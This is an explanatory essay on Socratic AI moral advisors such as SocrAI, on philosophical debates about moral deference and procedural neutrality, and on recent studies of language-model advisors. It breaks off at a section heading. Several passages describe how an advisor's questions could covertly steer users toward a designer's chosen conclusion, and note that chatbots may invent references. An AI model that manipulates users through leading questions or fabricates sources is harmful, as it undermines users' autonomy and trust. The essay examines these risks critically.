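# Socratic AI moral advisors, and the evidence that conversations with AI change beliefs

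## What a moral advisor is, and how improving judgment differs from supplying conclusions

An artificial moral advisor is an AI system built or used to help a person decide what is right. Philosophers proposed such systems before anyone could build a convincing one. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, described software modelled on the "ideal observer" of moral theory, a judge who is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, preferred a system that would question its users and leave the verdict to them. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since made both designs easy to try, and many people already take moral questions to general-purpose chatbots. The central dispute about advisors that question their users is whether asking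 questions instead of giving answers keeps them from steering those users. Steering means moving a user toward a conclusion that the system or its designer has favoured, openly or covertly, by intent or by default.

In a 2009 example by the Oxford philosopher Alison Hills, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral problems. She asks a friend she knows to be reliable, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Suppose she asks a chatbot instead. It might tell her that eating meat is wrong and that she should stop. Or it might ask her why it is wrong to hurt a dog, whether a pig differs from a dog in that respect, and whether her answer would change if the pig had lived well. Eleanor could give up meat after either conversation, but the questions, if they went well, would give her reasons she could state and use again, rather than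 only a verdict.

In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai call an advisor that tells users what to conclude an authority machine, and one that prompts users' own thinking an inspiration machine. They argue that the difference depends on whether the user treats the output as an instruction or as something to think about, which the system's design influences. Asking a diner whether she is *sure* she wants the steak over the vegan pizza is a way of telling her not to order the steak, even though it is phrased as a question. A flat statement that steak is the right choice because it will bring her the most pleasure can prompt her to think, since it puts into words a reason she may have been acting on without examining it.

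### Direct and indirect enhancement

Both kinds of machine belong to the older project of moral enhancement, the deliberate attempt to make people morally better by education, drugs, software or other means. Much of the recent debate concerned biological methods, such as whether the hormone oxytocin might make people more generous or brain stimulation might make them less impulsive. *Moral Neuroenhancement* (2017), a handbook chapter on these techniques, gives a good reason to doubt that strengthening one admirable trait makes anyone better. Empathy, for example, exhausts grief counsellors who cannot keep some distance from their clients, and it draws donations to one identifiable sick child when the same money would help many anonymous patients. The chapter recommends improving the higher-order ability to know when empathy is a good guide and to feel it or hold it back accordingly.

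Schaefer (2015), in *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, drew a similar distinction, which later writers on AI advisors took up. An enhancement is direct when its designer aims to bring people's beliefs, motives or actions into line with what the designer believes is morally correct. It is indirect when the designer aims to make people more reliable at reaching correct beliefs, motives and actions, without specifying what those are. Persuading the public that eating meat is wrong, by any technique, would be direct. Helping people spot contradictions in their own views, clarify concepts such as "killing", or resist confirmation bias (giving too much weight to whatever supports one's existing opinion) would be indirect. Schaefer also counts help with weakness of will as indirect, because it brings people's conduct closer to their own considered judgment.

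Schaefer's case against direct enhancement borrows from John Stuart Mill's defence of free opinion. The designer of an enhancement programme may be mistaken, and a programme that converts a whole population to the designer's view also removes the dissenters who might have exposed the mistake. It also makes people's own reasoning more or less obsolete and replaces their will with the designer's. Schaefer argues that promoting only traits everybody approves of, such as altruism, wouldn't avoid the problem, because people disagree about how much altruism morality demands and the designer would have to choose an answer. His argument is aimed at large-scale enhancement. A friend who talks one person out of eating meat hardly affects the range of opinion in a society, but a popular chatbot that gave everyone the same answer might.

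*Moral Neuroenhancement* questions whether direct enhancement differs much from ordinary upbringing, in which adults instil particular values in children and often explain them only later or never. The comparison is fair, but Schaefer can accept it because he thinks public moral education should teach students how to think through moral issues without insisting on the answers. He also exempts argument from most of his objections. Trying to convince Eleanor that eating meat is wrong may technically be direct enhancement, since it aims at a particular belief, but it appeals to reasons and leaves the decision with her. So on his account, an advisor can do worse than state a conclusion and give the reasons for it.

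Direct and indirect enhancement are harder to distinguish when better reasoning predictably leads to one conclusion. Schaefer discusses a designer who wants people to be more altruistic and believes that training certain kinds of reasoning is the best way to achieve this. He classes this as direct enhancement because the designer has chosen the reasoning for its results, which "puts the cart before the horse". But suppose that people who check their views about animals for consistency usually end up opposed to factory farming. One designer builds a consistency-checking advisor because consistency is part of thinking well, and another builds the same advisor because it produces opponents of factory farming. The software, the conversations and the effect on public opinion would all be identical. Schaefer's distinction depends partly on the designer's intentions, so it separates the two cases,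 but a user would have no way to tell which advisor she was using.

A more practical test is to ask what the designer would have done if the results had gone the other way. A designer who would have dropped consistency-checking if it had left users comfortable with eating meat was aiming at the conclusion. The test does not catch a designer who merely foresees where users will end up and does not mind. By Schaefer's definition, that designer is not engaged in direct enhancement, which seems a little too lenient when there are millions of users. Schaefer grants that indirect enhancement cannot be fully neutral, because deciding which processes make moral judgment more reliable already means taking a substantive position. He also accepts that judging an advisor by how many users reached the right answer would turn the project into direct enhancement, so evaluators have to measure the reasoning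 itself.

### Moral deference and moral understanding

Even if eating meat is wrong, how Eleanor finds out may matter. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, explored this question with an imaginary phone app that answers moral questions as Google Maps answers questions about streets. Relying on the map is reasonable, but relying on the moral app struck Howell as a mistake of some kind, even assuming that there are moral truths and the app reports them correctly.

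Howell defines deference as forming and sustaining a belief on the basis that someone else believes it. If a chatbot tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong, and she then sees why and holds the view for that reason, she no longer sustains it by deference. Howell also distinguishes three kinds of deference, which he finds progressively more troubling. Eleanor might rely on an advisor for facts, such as whether fish can suffer, which almost nobody objects to. She might ask what follows from values she already holds, using the advisor as what Howell calls a "moral calculator". Or she might ask whether animal suffering matters at all, and adopt from the advisor a value she never had.

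One explanation of what is wrong with supplying conclusions is that a verdict can transmit knowledge without understanding. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) treats moral understanding as a set of six abilities. If eating meat is wrong because farming causes great suffering, someone who understands this can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in her own words. She can draw the conclusion from the reason and supply the reason for the conclusion, and she can do both in similar cases. Someone who has only the verdict won't know what to say about eggs or leather. Hills compares understanding to know-how, such as knowing how to swim, which comes with practice and which other people cannot simply give you. She adds that an action has full moral worth only if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody told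 him to does the right thing but gets no moral credit for it.

Howell doubts that a lack of understanding fully explains what is wrong with moral deference. He describes Ursula, who reliably does the right thing and feels the right way about it but is bad at giving reasons. She still seems admirable. He thinks the trouble with a belief adopted through deference is that it is isolated from the rest of a person's character. Eleanor may accept that eating meat is wrong and still feel nothing about slaughterhouses, want her steak as much as before, and fail to notice that her new belief conflicts with several old ones. Hills replies that a judgment reached by intuition can be just as isolated, and that a belief taken on trust may be a first step toward an integrated outlook. That reply seems right, and it shifts the focus from the moment of deference to what the person does with the belief afterwards.

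The main argument on the other side is that we defer to experts all the time and would be foolish to stop. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, argues that moral advice works like medical advice. An engaged couple wondering whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more toward the wedding might ask a friend with no stake in the answer, just as a doctor might ask a colleague to read a friend's X-ray. Some people are also better at detecting unfairness or bullying because they have seen more of it. Sliwa agrees that something has gone wrong in Eleanor's case, but attributes this to the topic. Thoughtful people disagree about eating meat, and another equally sensible friend would have told her the opposite, so she can't settle the question by trusting one friend, just as the owner of a disputed Monet can't settle its authenticity by trusting one expert.

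These philosophers disagree less than their titles suggest. Howell concedes that when finding out for oneself would be burdensome, one should almost always defer to someone else, because otherwise one risks doing wrong. Hills says that some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. They still disagree about whether people lose anything of value when they defer.

Sliwa's argument gives designers reasons both for and against an advisor that asks questions instead of giving verdicts. A chatbot's bare verdict is poor evidence on a question as contested as eating meat. But Sliwa also observes that a person with a stake in the answer may use further reflection to rationalise good advice away, and an advisor that only asks questions gives her plenty of room to do so. When the source is a machine of unknown reliability, reasons have a clear advantage over verdicts, because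 a user can weigh a reason without trusting its source. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) makes this point and reports experiments on whether people respond to the reasons or the verdicts.

### Language models, system prompts and the terms of an experiment

A language model is a program that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text, and it produces whole replies by repeating that step. Companies train these models on enormous amounts of writing, then train them further to be helpful in conversation. Either stage of training can make a model lean one way on a moral question, even if nobody built a moral theory into it.

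It can also come from the system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer writes to tell a language model how to behave in a conversation. One system prompt might tell the model to ask Eleanor about her views on meat and recommend nothing. Another might tell it to ask questions designed to lead her to become a vegetarian. She would see only questions in both cases. Researchers can easily change a sentence in the system prompt, keep the model the same, and compare the effects on the people who talk to it.

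Suppose researchers ask participants to rate the statement "eating meat is wrong" from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with a chatbot. *Random assignment* means that chance decides who discusses meat and who goes into the *control group*, which might discuss gardening instead. Because participants do not choose their group, any difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce must come from the conversation about meat.

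Studies use different scales, so researchers often report a *standardised effect size*. This is usually Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. If the group that discussed meat averages 46, the control group averages 40 and the standard deviation is 20, then *d* = (46 − 40) / 20 = 0.3. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 62 percent of the people who discussed meat would score above the control group's average, compared with 50 percent if the conversation had no effect. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Cohen's *d* measures how far people's answers moved, but not whether their reasoning improved. To learn whether a change lasts, researchers ask the same question again at a *follow-up* days or months later.

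*Regression to the mean* can mislead researchers who study people with strong opinions. Suppose researchers recruit only people who answered above 90. Some of them always answer that way, while others would normally say 80 but happened to feel strongly that day. When the researchers ask again, the average will drop, even if nobody has had a conversation in between. A control group recruited by the same rule will show the same drop, so researchers can subtract it to find the effect of the conversation. Without a control group, a chatbot that had no effect could appear to have made its users more moderate.

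## How a Socratic moral advisor is meant to work

Lara and Deckers proposed a Socratic advisor after rejecting two other ways of using AI to make people more moral. In what they call exhaustive enhancement, a machine decides what is right and people obey it. In auxiliary enhancement, users supply their values and the machine works out what they should do given those values. In Socratic enhancement, users work this out themselves while the machine questions their reasoning. An exhaustive system would forbid a user named Eleanor to eat meat. An auxiliary system would find her a restaurant that suits her concern for animals, and a Socratic one would ask her what that concern consists of.

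### Machines that decide

Exhaustive enhancement could work directly, through a brain implant that controls what people do, for example, or indirectly, with a machine or a government punishing anyone who departs from the system's rulings. Lara and Deckers raise five objections. First, people disagree about which moral theory the machine should follow. Second, designers make programming errors, and hardware fails. Third, a computer cannot make moral judgments. Fourth, a society that obeyed a machine would stop making moral progress, since a system built in the nineteenth century would have preserved that century's views about slavery and the role of women. Fifth, people who no longer make moral decisions would lose the ability to make them.

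One way around the first objection is to have the machine learn from people's moral judgments. Researchers at MIT tried this for driverless cars, asking more than two million people in over two hundred countries whom a car should save in an unavoidable accident. The answers varied considerably between cultures, so many of the people who had to obey the average opinion would still find it questionable.

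Lara and Deckers's objection that computers cannot make moral judgments has held up least well. They imagine Geoff, who thinks it fine to eat mussels and finds some unfamiliar creatures on a beach that look just like them. As he is about to boil them, they speak to him. Lara and Deckers argue that Geoff might be moved to spare them, whereas a computer, lacking emotional sensitivity, could only apply criteria specified in advance and would presumably tell him to boil them. A current language model would easily point out that the creatures' ability to speak is a reason to reconsider. It may not grasp why this matters as Geoff does, but the practical failure that Lara and Deckers predicted does not occur. Their worries about moral progress and lost skills don't depend on the machine being bad at ethics. If anything, these worries are more serious with a better machine, because people would have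 more reason to obey it.

### Machines that advise from the user's own values

Two proposals for auxiliary enhancement came from Oxford. In *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, Savulescu and Maslen (2015) proposed a system that would monitor its users, make them aware of their biases and advise them on what to do. The user would rank values chosen from a list, and the system would recommend whatever fitted the ranking. For example, it might advise a user who ranked loyalty above honesty to keep a friend's secret.

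Giubilini and Savulescu took their ideal observer from the philosopher Roderick Firth, who defined it in 1952. Firth's observer is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, knows every non-moral fact, can picture all those facts at once and is otherwise like a normal person. In Firth's theory, a statement is a moral one because such an observer would react to it in a certain way, for instance with approval. Giubilini and Savulescu dropped the idea that the observer speaks from a single absolute standpoint. Their software would only give advice about what you ought to do if you hold particular principles.

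In the proposal's opening example, a person with an empty cup cares about the environment but doesn't know what the cup is made of or where the contents of each bin end up. The software would have this information and would tell her which bin to use. Someone who wanted to be a good Catholic but was unsure what that required in a particular case could choose a version programmed by Catholic experts. Experts would also build basic moral filters into every version to prevent it from, for example, advising anyone to kill or steal.

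Lara and Deckers object that the user of either system remains too passive. Once she has picked her values, she only has to accept or reject each recommendation. She does not need to understand how it follows from her values, so she gets no practice in working that out. If the software broke down, she would decide no better than before. They also object that nothing leads her to question her values. She can change her ranking whenever she likes, but people seldom change their values, and are even less likely to when an apparently reliable machine keeps turning those values into advice. Savulescu and Maslen had conceded that their system might encourage deference more than deeper reflection.

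These objections are fair to the ranking system but a little unfair to the ideal observer. Giubilini and Savulescu would let their software ask users what they find morally appropriate in different situations and work out a set of rules from the answers. They also expect some of its advice to shock users. A user who had chosen utilitarian principles might be told to give half of her income to charity. She might then decide to give a third instead, or conclude that she is not a utilitarian after all. This is real reflection on her values, but it happens only when the advice surprises her. If her values were mistaken but she was comfortable with them, the advice would give her no reason to question them. Still, many everyday cases don't call for reflection on values. The person at the bins with her cup already knows what she cares about, and asking her why she cares would only delay her.

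An advisor that starts from the user's values can still steer the user. Giubilini and Savulescu think moral relativism is mistaken and describe their relativist advisor as a practical first step away from it. More advanced versions might suggest choices that admired moral leaders made in similar situations, and the ideal version would be an advisor and "perhaps even persuader".

Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, also found Savulescu and Maslen's advisor too weak to guide anybody's behaviour, but drew almost the opposite conclusion to Lara and Deckers. He wanted a machine that would present arguments from theories such as Kantianism and utilitarianism, hoping they would persuade people who respond to reasons.

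### The first and the last word

In the Socratic design, the user "always has the first and the final word". She proposes a solution to her problem before the machine says anything about it, the machine looks for weaknesses in her reasons, and she decides what to do. Lara and Deckers introduce this rule so that the advisor cannot settle the matter for her. Because she must go first, she cannot simply wait for an answer and agree with it, and the machine's questions concern her own argument.

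A machine that follows this rule still chooses which of the user's reasons to challenge, how hard to press and when to stop. To address this, Lara and Deckers separately require algorithms that keep the machine from favouring particular values or ethical theories. They do not explain how such algorithms would work, and philosophers dispute whether any standard of good reasoning could be neutral in this way.

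Several older teaching programs had tried to help users think without giving them a solution. One was about Dax Cowart, a real patient with severe and very painful burns who had insisted on his right to stop treatment. Students watched interviews with Cowart and with his doctor, lawyer and mother. Every so often they said whether the doctors should let him die, then saw material that might make them reconsider. Another program, Ethos, took engineering students through a decision in steps, from defining the problem to listing the alternatives and evaluating each one. These programs could show only material their makers had prepared. Lara and Deckers wanted a system that could respond to whatever the user said.

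### The six functions

Lara and Deckers give their advisor six functions.

*Factual support.* Facts alone cannot prove a moral judgment, but a false factual premise can undermine one. If Eleanor defends eating fish by saying that fish feel no pain, the advisor should tell her about the research on fish pain. Lara and Deckers even say that the system should "require" users to modify judgments that have no empirical basis.

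A Socratic moral advisor would help the user clarify her concepts. Words such as "death", "guilt" and "person" have several meanings, and an argument may depend on which one the speaker means. The advisor would draw on dictionaries, records of how people use words and the work of experts in ethics, and ask the user what she means.

The advisor would check the user's logic, pointing out fallacies either by setting out her argument formally or by comparing it with a list of common errors. It would also test whether her judgments fit together. She might justify one action because it makes everybody happier, and another because it respects a person regardless of anybody's happiness. Lara and Deckers want the advisor to then ask her for a higher criterion that reconciles the two. Logic alone doesn't require such a criterion, since a person can hold two basic principles without contradicting herself.

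*Ethical plausibility.* The advisor would tell the user what the main ethical theories imply about her problem. Because theoretical reasoning sometimes leads to absurd conclusions, it would also warn her when she strays far from common sense or the law, without assuming that either is correct.

The advisor would use sensors to monitor the user's body and surroundings, and would warn her when she was not fit to make a moral decision. It would check for factors such as lack of sleep, a long gap since her last meal, unusual hormone levels, drugs, heat and noise.

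After the user has made a decision, the advisor would help her act on it. This role is modeled on software that combines a patient's symptoms with medical databases and suggests a diagnosis and treatment to the doctor. The advisor would take the user's decision as given and work out how it would affect other people and which action would fit it best.

The sample questions that accompany this list vary a good deal in how much they assume. "What makes you think that?" assumes almost nothing, while "Are you aware that both assertions are contradictory?" presupposes that the user has contradicted herself. So the Socratic advisor recommends no verdict, but it does tell people they are wrong about facts, meanings and logic. A user who trusts it on those points may well change her moral view as a result, and her reasons for doing so will be good only if the advisor is right.

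### What Lara specified for SocrAI

Lara (2021) developed the proposal further in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* and named the assistant SocrAI. He wanted it to strengthen autonomy, which he understands as governing oneself by values one has thought about and identifies with, and having the self-control to act on them.

Lara modeled SocrAI on the Socrates of the *Theaetetus*, who compares himself to a midwife, who has no child of her own to offer but knows how to help others give birth. Lara hoped that users would cooperate with an assistant that had no doctrine to teach. He chose this model over Socrates' best-known method, the *elenchus*, in which Socrates asks questions until his partner's beliefs turn out to contradict one another. In Plato's early dialogues people often react to the *elenchus* with hostility, partly because Socrates professes ignorance while relying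 on a doctrine of his own, as Lara thinks he does in the *Meno*. Lara admits that many users will still find SocrAI unpleasant, and that the only willing users will be people who already share, to some extent, Socrates' belief that an unexamined life is not worth living. This limits its value for moral enhancement, because the people who most need to examine their views may be the least willing to answer its questions.

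SocrAI's designers would program in the rules of good reasoning, and the system would learn from experience how to get users to follow them. It might learn, for example, that letting an imprecise argument run to its end teaches people more than correcting it straight away. Lara thinks this learning is safe because the system is designed only to improve arguments, not to reach any moral conclusion. But users would not know that the system was holding back corrections, even if this taught them well. Safety also depends on how the system measures the quality of an argument. If the measure favours some conclusions, the system will learn to produce them.

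Lara also rules out any human or animal form, since people become attached to companion robots and credit them with minds, and "affective computing", the techniques by which machines imitate a user's emotions and attitudes. In the earlier proposal, Lara and Deckers had predicted that people would trust an assistant more if its personality resembled their own, and had counted this as an advantage. Two years later, Lara feared that this resemblance would make users dependent on the assistant and easier for a malicious designer to manipulate. He adds that a cold machine might suit people who are too shy or irritable to work with a human teacher.

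Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) give this rule some support in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*. They asked 758 people to imagine taking moral dilemmas to a chatbot. People who saw chatbots as more humanlike and alive also saw them as more autonomous, and those who saw them as more autonomous credited them with more moral ability. These are associations, so they don't show that a plainer design would reduce misplaced trust. The survey also suggests that Lara's precautions would not be enough, because people who found chatbots likeable or intelligent credited them with more morality too, whether or not they thought the chatbots were autonomous. A language model without a face or a name still converses fluently, which may be enough to make it seem humanlike and wise.

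To earn users' trust, SocrAI would let them pause the dialogue at any time and ask where the information behind a question comes from and how authoritative it is. This safeguard is useful for an advisor that works by asking questions, because a question can assume a factual claim that the user would have challenged if it had been stated directly.

Lara's main addition to the six functions is an exercise in cognitive empathy, working out what another person thinks and feels without necessarily wanting to help. Users would put on a virtual-reality headset and experience a situation from the position of someone else involved. Lara limits the exercise to cognitive empathy to keep SocrAI neutral, since training people to feel compassion would promote a value. But he also expects the experience to make users more motivated to take other people's perspectives seriously and act on them. That is hard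 to reconcile with neutrality. Making people more considerate may be a good idea, but a designer who includes an exercise for that purpose has taken a moral position.

A system that trains only the intellect may not motivate people to act morally, because a person can know what is right and still not do it. Lara answers that a convincing argument can stir emotions and desires, and that people are more strongly moved by conclusions they have reached through their own effort. He offers this as a plausible assumption and cites no experiment that tested it. If this is true, Socratic advisors are both more useful and more dangerous. An advisor that used questions to lead Eleanor to a conclusion chosen in advance would leave her more committed to it than one that stated it, because she would regard it as her own. Lara and Deckers seem to welcome this power when they write that, with such an assistant,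 "resisting the force of reason will be much more difficult".

### An invented conversation about expenses

The following conversation is invented. Eleanor notices that her colleague Martin has claimed £180 for twelve taxi rides on days when he came to work by bus. She asks a Socratic advisor whether she should report him, and it begins by asking what she thinks. She says that she should keep quiet, because the sum is tiny and everyone pads their expenses.

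The advisor asks Eleanor how she knows that everyone does it (*factual support*). She can name one other person. It asks whether by "padding" she means rounding up a real fare or claiming for a journey that never took place (*conceptual clarity*). She meant rounding up, which isn't what Martin did. It asks whether she would also keep quiet if a temp she hardly knew had taken £180 from the petty cash, and if not, what the difference is (*logic*). She says she would report the temp, and that the main difference seems to be that she likes Martin.

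The advisor then mentions that most employers treat false claims as misconduct. It adds that someone concerned mainly with consequences would compare the firm's loss with what Martin stands to lose, while someone concerned mainly with fairness would think of the colleagues who pay their own fares. It asks whether any of this changes her view (*ethical plausibility*). She now thinks that somebody should stop him, but that getting him sacked over £180 would be cruel. She has mentioned that it is one in the morning and that she quarrelled with Martin that afternoon about holiday dates, so the advisor asks whether she wants to decide tonight (*the user's condition*).

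The next day, Eleanor decides to speak to Martin privately and report him only if he refuses to repay the money. Without saying whether it agrees, the advisor asks what she will do if he denies everything and whether her contract requires her to report what she knows (*carrying out the decision*).

Eleanor made the decision herself and can explain it, and the advisor never recommended one, but the advisor's questions still influenced her. The comparison with the temp made silence harder to defend. The advisor could have tested her consistency just as well by asking whether she had reported the manager who printed his wedding invitations on the office printer, which would have made silence easier to defend. Both questions are reasonable, but a user who hears only one has no way of noticing the other.

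### What has become possible since

Much of this was speculative when Lara and Deckers wrote. They imagined a voice assistant that would take in information from scientific and linguistic databases, body sensors, virtual-reality devices and perhaps brain interfaces. In 2021 Lara still described conversation with virtual assistants as slow and sometimes ineffective, and expected that many people would be unable to afford SocrAI at first. He placed his hopes in Project Debater, an IBM system that built arguments from legal and academic databases, and in GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. He also noted that these techniques were aimed at arguing as convincingly as possible, and that a Socratic assistant would have to use them for a different purpose.

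Anyone can now make a rough version of SocrAI with a system prompt of a few sentences. Current chatbots converse quickly in many languages and are available at any hour, often for free. They can check a factual claim, distinguish the senses of a word, find a contradiction, summarise what rival theories imply and help plan a difficult conversation. They have information about a user's tiredness or hunger only if she mentions it or connects a device that measures it. They also can't always provide reliable sources on request. A chatbot that has searched the web can link to the pages it found, but one that relies on its training has no record of where a claim came from and may invent a reference.

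Using language models also created a problem that the original design did not have. Lara expected designers to write SocrAI's standards of reasoning into it explicitly, so that people could inspect them. A language model picks up its standards and any moral leanings from its training, and instructing it to be neutral in a system prompt doesn't remove them.

Nobody seems to have published a test of SocrAI with real users. The University of Granada's *Proyectos* page lists a project called SocrAI3, which Lara led from 2020 to 2023 on a budget of €45,000, but its title describes a study of the assistant's ethical aspects. The Granada philosopher Jon Rueda told Nautilus in *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?* (2023) that nobody had developed the assistant commercially, although some companies had contacted Lara about it.

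The closest thing to a test of the design is an experiment on language models with no human users. In *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, Wu, Wang and Liu (2026) wrote system prompts for four characters: a Socratic questioner, a comforting "guardian angel", a rational counsellor and a "virtue exemplar" that combined the other three. They tested each character on five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, using six dilemmas, such as that of an employee who discovers serious financial fraud. In three standard messages, the researchers described the dilemma, then voiced resistance, then asked what the model would choose in the user's place. Coders rated the resulting 360 replies from 1 to 7 on six qualities.

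The Socratic character did best at supporting the user's autonomy, prompting her to think and staying neutral about values, even though she pressed it for a verdict in the last message. It did poorly at recognising emotions. It averaged 5.95 across the six qualities, the highest of the four, while the virtue exemplar averaged 5.64. The researchers then multiplied each average by a balance score, which penalises uneven performance, and this moved the virtue exemplar up to first place and the Socratic character down to third. The ranking therefore depends on how much one minds an advisor that is excellent at some things and cold at others, and Lara, who wanted a cold assistant, might not mind.

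The experiment shows that current models can keep up a Socratic manner for three messages when instructed to in a system prompt, but it can't show that anybody reasons better afterwards. Some leading questions also earn credit in the ratings. Wu and colleagues give this example of a constructive challenge to someone afraid of losing their job: "what impact might not reporting have on your professional integrity". That is a good question for a frightened employee to consider, but it plainly favours reporting.

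Other researchers have built advisors of the auxiliary kind. In *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, Kim and Ahn (2026) divided moral deliberation into twenty steps and assigned them to several language models. Some models propose principles and others produce counterarguments, and the system then gives advice. Versions with several models scored higher than a version with one on how well they justified their advice, but the system's own models did the scoring. Kim and Ahn present the benefit to users only as a hypothesis.

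Tests with people come from neighbouring fields. Held's *AI-Facilitated Cognitive Reappraisal via Socrates 2.0* reports a feasibility study in which 61 adults used a Socratic chatbot to re-examine distressing thoughts, as a patient might with a therapist. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), people discussed the ethics of technology design in groups that included AI agents. Participants became much better at noticing ethical issues (*d* = 1.43) and at reasoning about consequences (*d* = 1.28). Those figures compare the same people before and after the session, so familiarity with the test, or the discussion with other people, could account for some of the gain. *Beyond argumentation* tested an AI-led Socratic dialogue in experiments with 5,000 participants, but measured how much their political opinions changed, not how well they reasoned.

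## Whether rules of good reasoning can be neutral between moral views

Lara does not think that asking questions is enough to ensure that a user's values are her own, because she could answer every question herself and still reach the conclusion the designer wanted. If the designer's values heavily directed her thinking, the resulting values are not really hers. He therefore adds that SocrAI is neutral because it applies only procedural standards, which tell people how to reason (consistently, precisely and with accurate facts) and favour no moral conclusion. On this argument, the values a user reaches with SocrAI are her own, as autonomy in his sense requires.

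The argument depends mostly on the claim about procedural standards. Lara also sees a practical advantage in these standards, which is that they seldom conflict. Making a concept more precise, for example, rarely makes an argument less logical. A machine built on moral principles such as honesty and kindness needs a way to resolve conflicts between them, and he doubts that even rules agreed on by experts would resolve them all.

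### Procedural moral enhancement

Lara took the idea partly from Schaefer and Savulescu's *Procedural Moral Enhancement* (2016). They wanted to make judges, jurors and members of ethics committees more likely to reach correct moral decisions. Identifying reliable committee members by counting their correct decisions would require already knowing the answers the committee has to find, so they look at how people think. They start from a 1951 paper by the political philosopher John Rawls, which describes "competent judges" by their abilities and habits of mind rather than their opinions.

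They settle on six criteria. *Logical competence* includes spotting contradictions. For example, someone can't consistently believe that the courts should punish every corrupt politician, that her favourite politician is mildly corrupt, and that the courts should leave him alone. *Conceptual understanding* means being clear about what a moral idea covers and how much weight it carries, and *empirical competence* means knowing and remembering the relevant facts. *Openness to revision* means being willing to change one's mind after finding a serious flaw in one's view. *Empathetic understanding* means being able to imagine what other people are going through. Like Lara's cognitive empathy, it does not include a wish to help. *Bias avoidance* means ignoring whatever is irrelevant to the judgment.

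The Socratic advisor's questions about facts, concepts and logic match three of these criteria, and Lara's empathy exercise matches a fourth. But Schaefer and Savulescu claim less for their criteria than Lara needs. They accept that some moral commitments, which they call minimal, may be necessary. Bias is the clearest case, because nobody can say which factors are irrelevant without taking a moral position. Depending on that position, a person who gives priority to her fellow citizens is either biased or being fair to them. Schaefer and Savulescu reply that such standards only determine which considerations count and leave the conclusion open. For readers who think this still assumes too much, they offer a weaker definition, on which people are biased only if they rely on factors that they themselves consider irrelevant. This definition is neutral, but it cannot count a thoroughgoing racist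 as biased, because he considers race relevant.

Openness has a similar problem, since some religious traditions treat steadfast belief as a virtue. Schaefer and Savulescu answer that these religions rely on openness to win converts, and that their members reject criticisms after considering them. This may be true of many believers, but the answer implies that they would give up their faith if the arguments against it were strong enough, and some would not accept that.

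Schaefer and Savulescu also have a different aim from Lara's. They want people to get moral questions right more often, whereas Lara wants people's values to be their own. If moral questions have right answers, a procedure that makes people more reliable has to move them toward those answers, so it cannot be neutral about where people end up. Lara can accept this, because a user who stops eating fish after learning that fish feel pain has changed her mind because of a fact, not the designer's values. But his argument requires the advisor to assume no moral view, and several parts of the design assume one.

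### Moral assumptions in the Socratic design

Lara and Deckers's advisor would warn users who stray from common sense or the law. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn decides not to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery. An advisor of the time, built to this design, would have warned Huck that the law and his neighbours disagreed with him, but would have given no such warning to a neighbour who turned Jim in. The warning leaves the decision to the user, and someone who disagrees with everybody around her may be mistaken. Even so, the design gives unconventional views extra scrutiny, which is odd given that Lara and Deckers reject obedience to machines partly because it would have preserved nineteenth-century opinions about slavery.

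Asking users for one ultimate criterion favours some moral theories over others. The British philosopher W. D. Ross held that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, repairing the harm we do and helping others, and that no formula ranks them. He would break a promise to meet a friend if he had to help the victims of an accident, but would keep it if breaking it would do only slightly more good. If the advisor asked him what higher criterion reconciles these judgments, he would say that there isn't one, and the advisor would treat his position as unfinished. A utilitarian, who thinks that the right action is always the one with the best consequences, could answer at once. Lara and Deckers concede that someone who denies that consistency is good makes no logical error, so on their account even consistency is a value, although almost everybody shares it. Requiring a single criterion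 is a further and much more controversial demand. Designers could drop it and have the advisor ask how the user decides when her principles conflict.

In his later paper, Lara also assumes that moral values must be justifiable from an impersonal standpoint "of equal consideration of the beliefs and interests of all", which he regards as a formal requirement of morality. A father who would save his own child before two strangers can meet this requirement by holding that every parent may do the same. But an egoist cannot meet it, and neither can someone who thinks that his own nation simply matters more than others. The word "all" is also open to interpretation, and the answer to Eleanor's question about meat depends almost entirely on whether it includes pigs.

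Lara and Deckers would also have experts help define words such as "person" and "death", because these words have moral content. The definitions matter for the same reason. An advisor whose experts define "person" to include a fetus will discuss abortion differently from one whose experts don't. Schaefer and Savulescu avoid this by treating conceptual understanding as a general skill of reflection and attention to detail, and letting people decide for themselves what justice is, for example.

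For *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, 53 people with training in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. About 83 percent of these people came from the United States, Britain or Canada. A separate part of the test covers five "major" theories, from Kant's ethics to modern contract theories, all Western. It does not cover Confucian, Buddhist or religious ethics.

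The test's designers checked whether the criteria favoured one side of a dilemma. For 30 cases, one group of experts wrote high-quality arguments for a randomly assigned conclusion and another group argued for the opposite one. The groups' average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, not a statistically significant difference. This is weaker evidence of neutrality than it seems, because the conclusions were assigned at random. Criteria that always favoured the more cautious option, for instance, would have helped both groups about equally. A better check would compare the scores for the two conclusions within each case. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reanalysed the test and traced part of the models' poor results to how the experts had worded their criteria and what they had left out. It recommends standards that allow more than one reasonable path through a case.

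### Sophists and reasonable views

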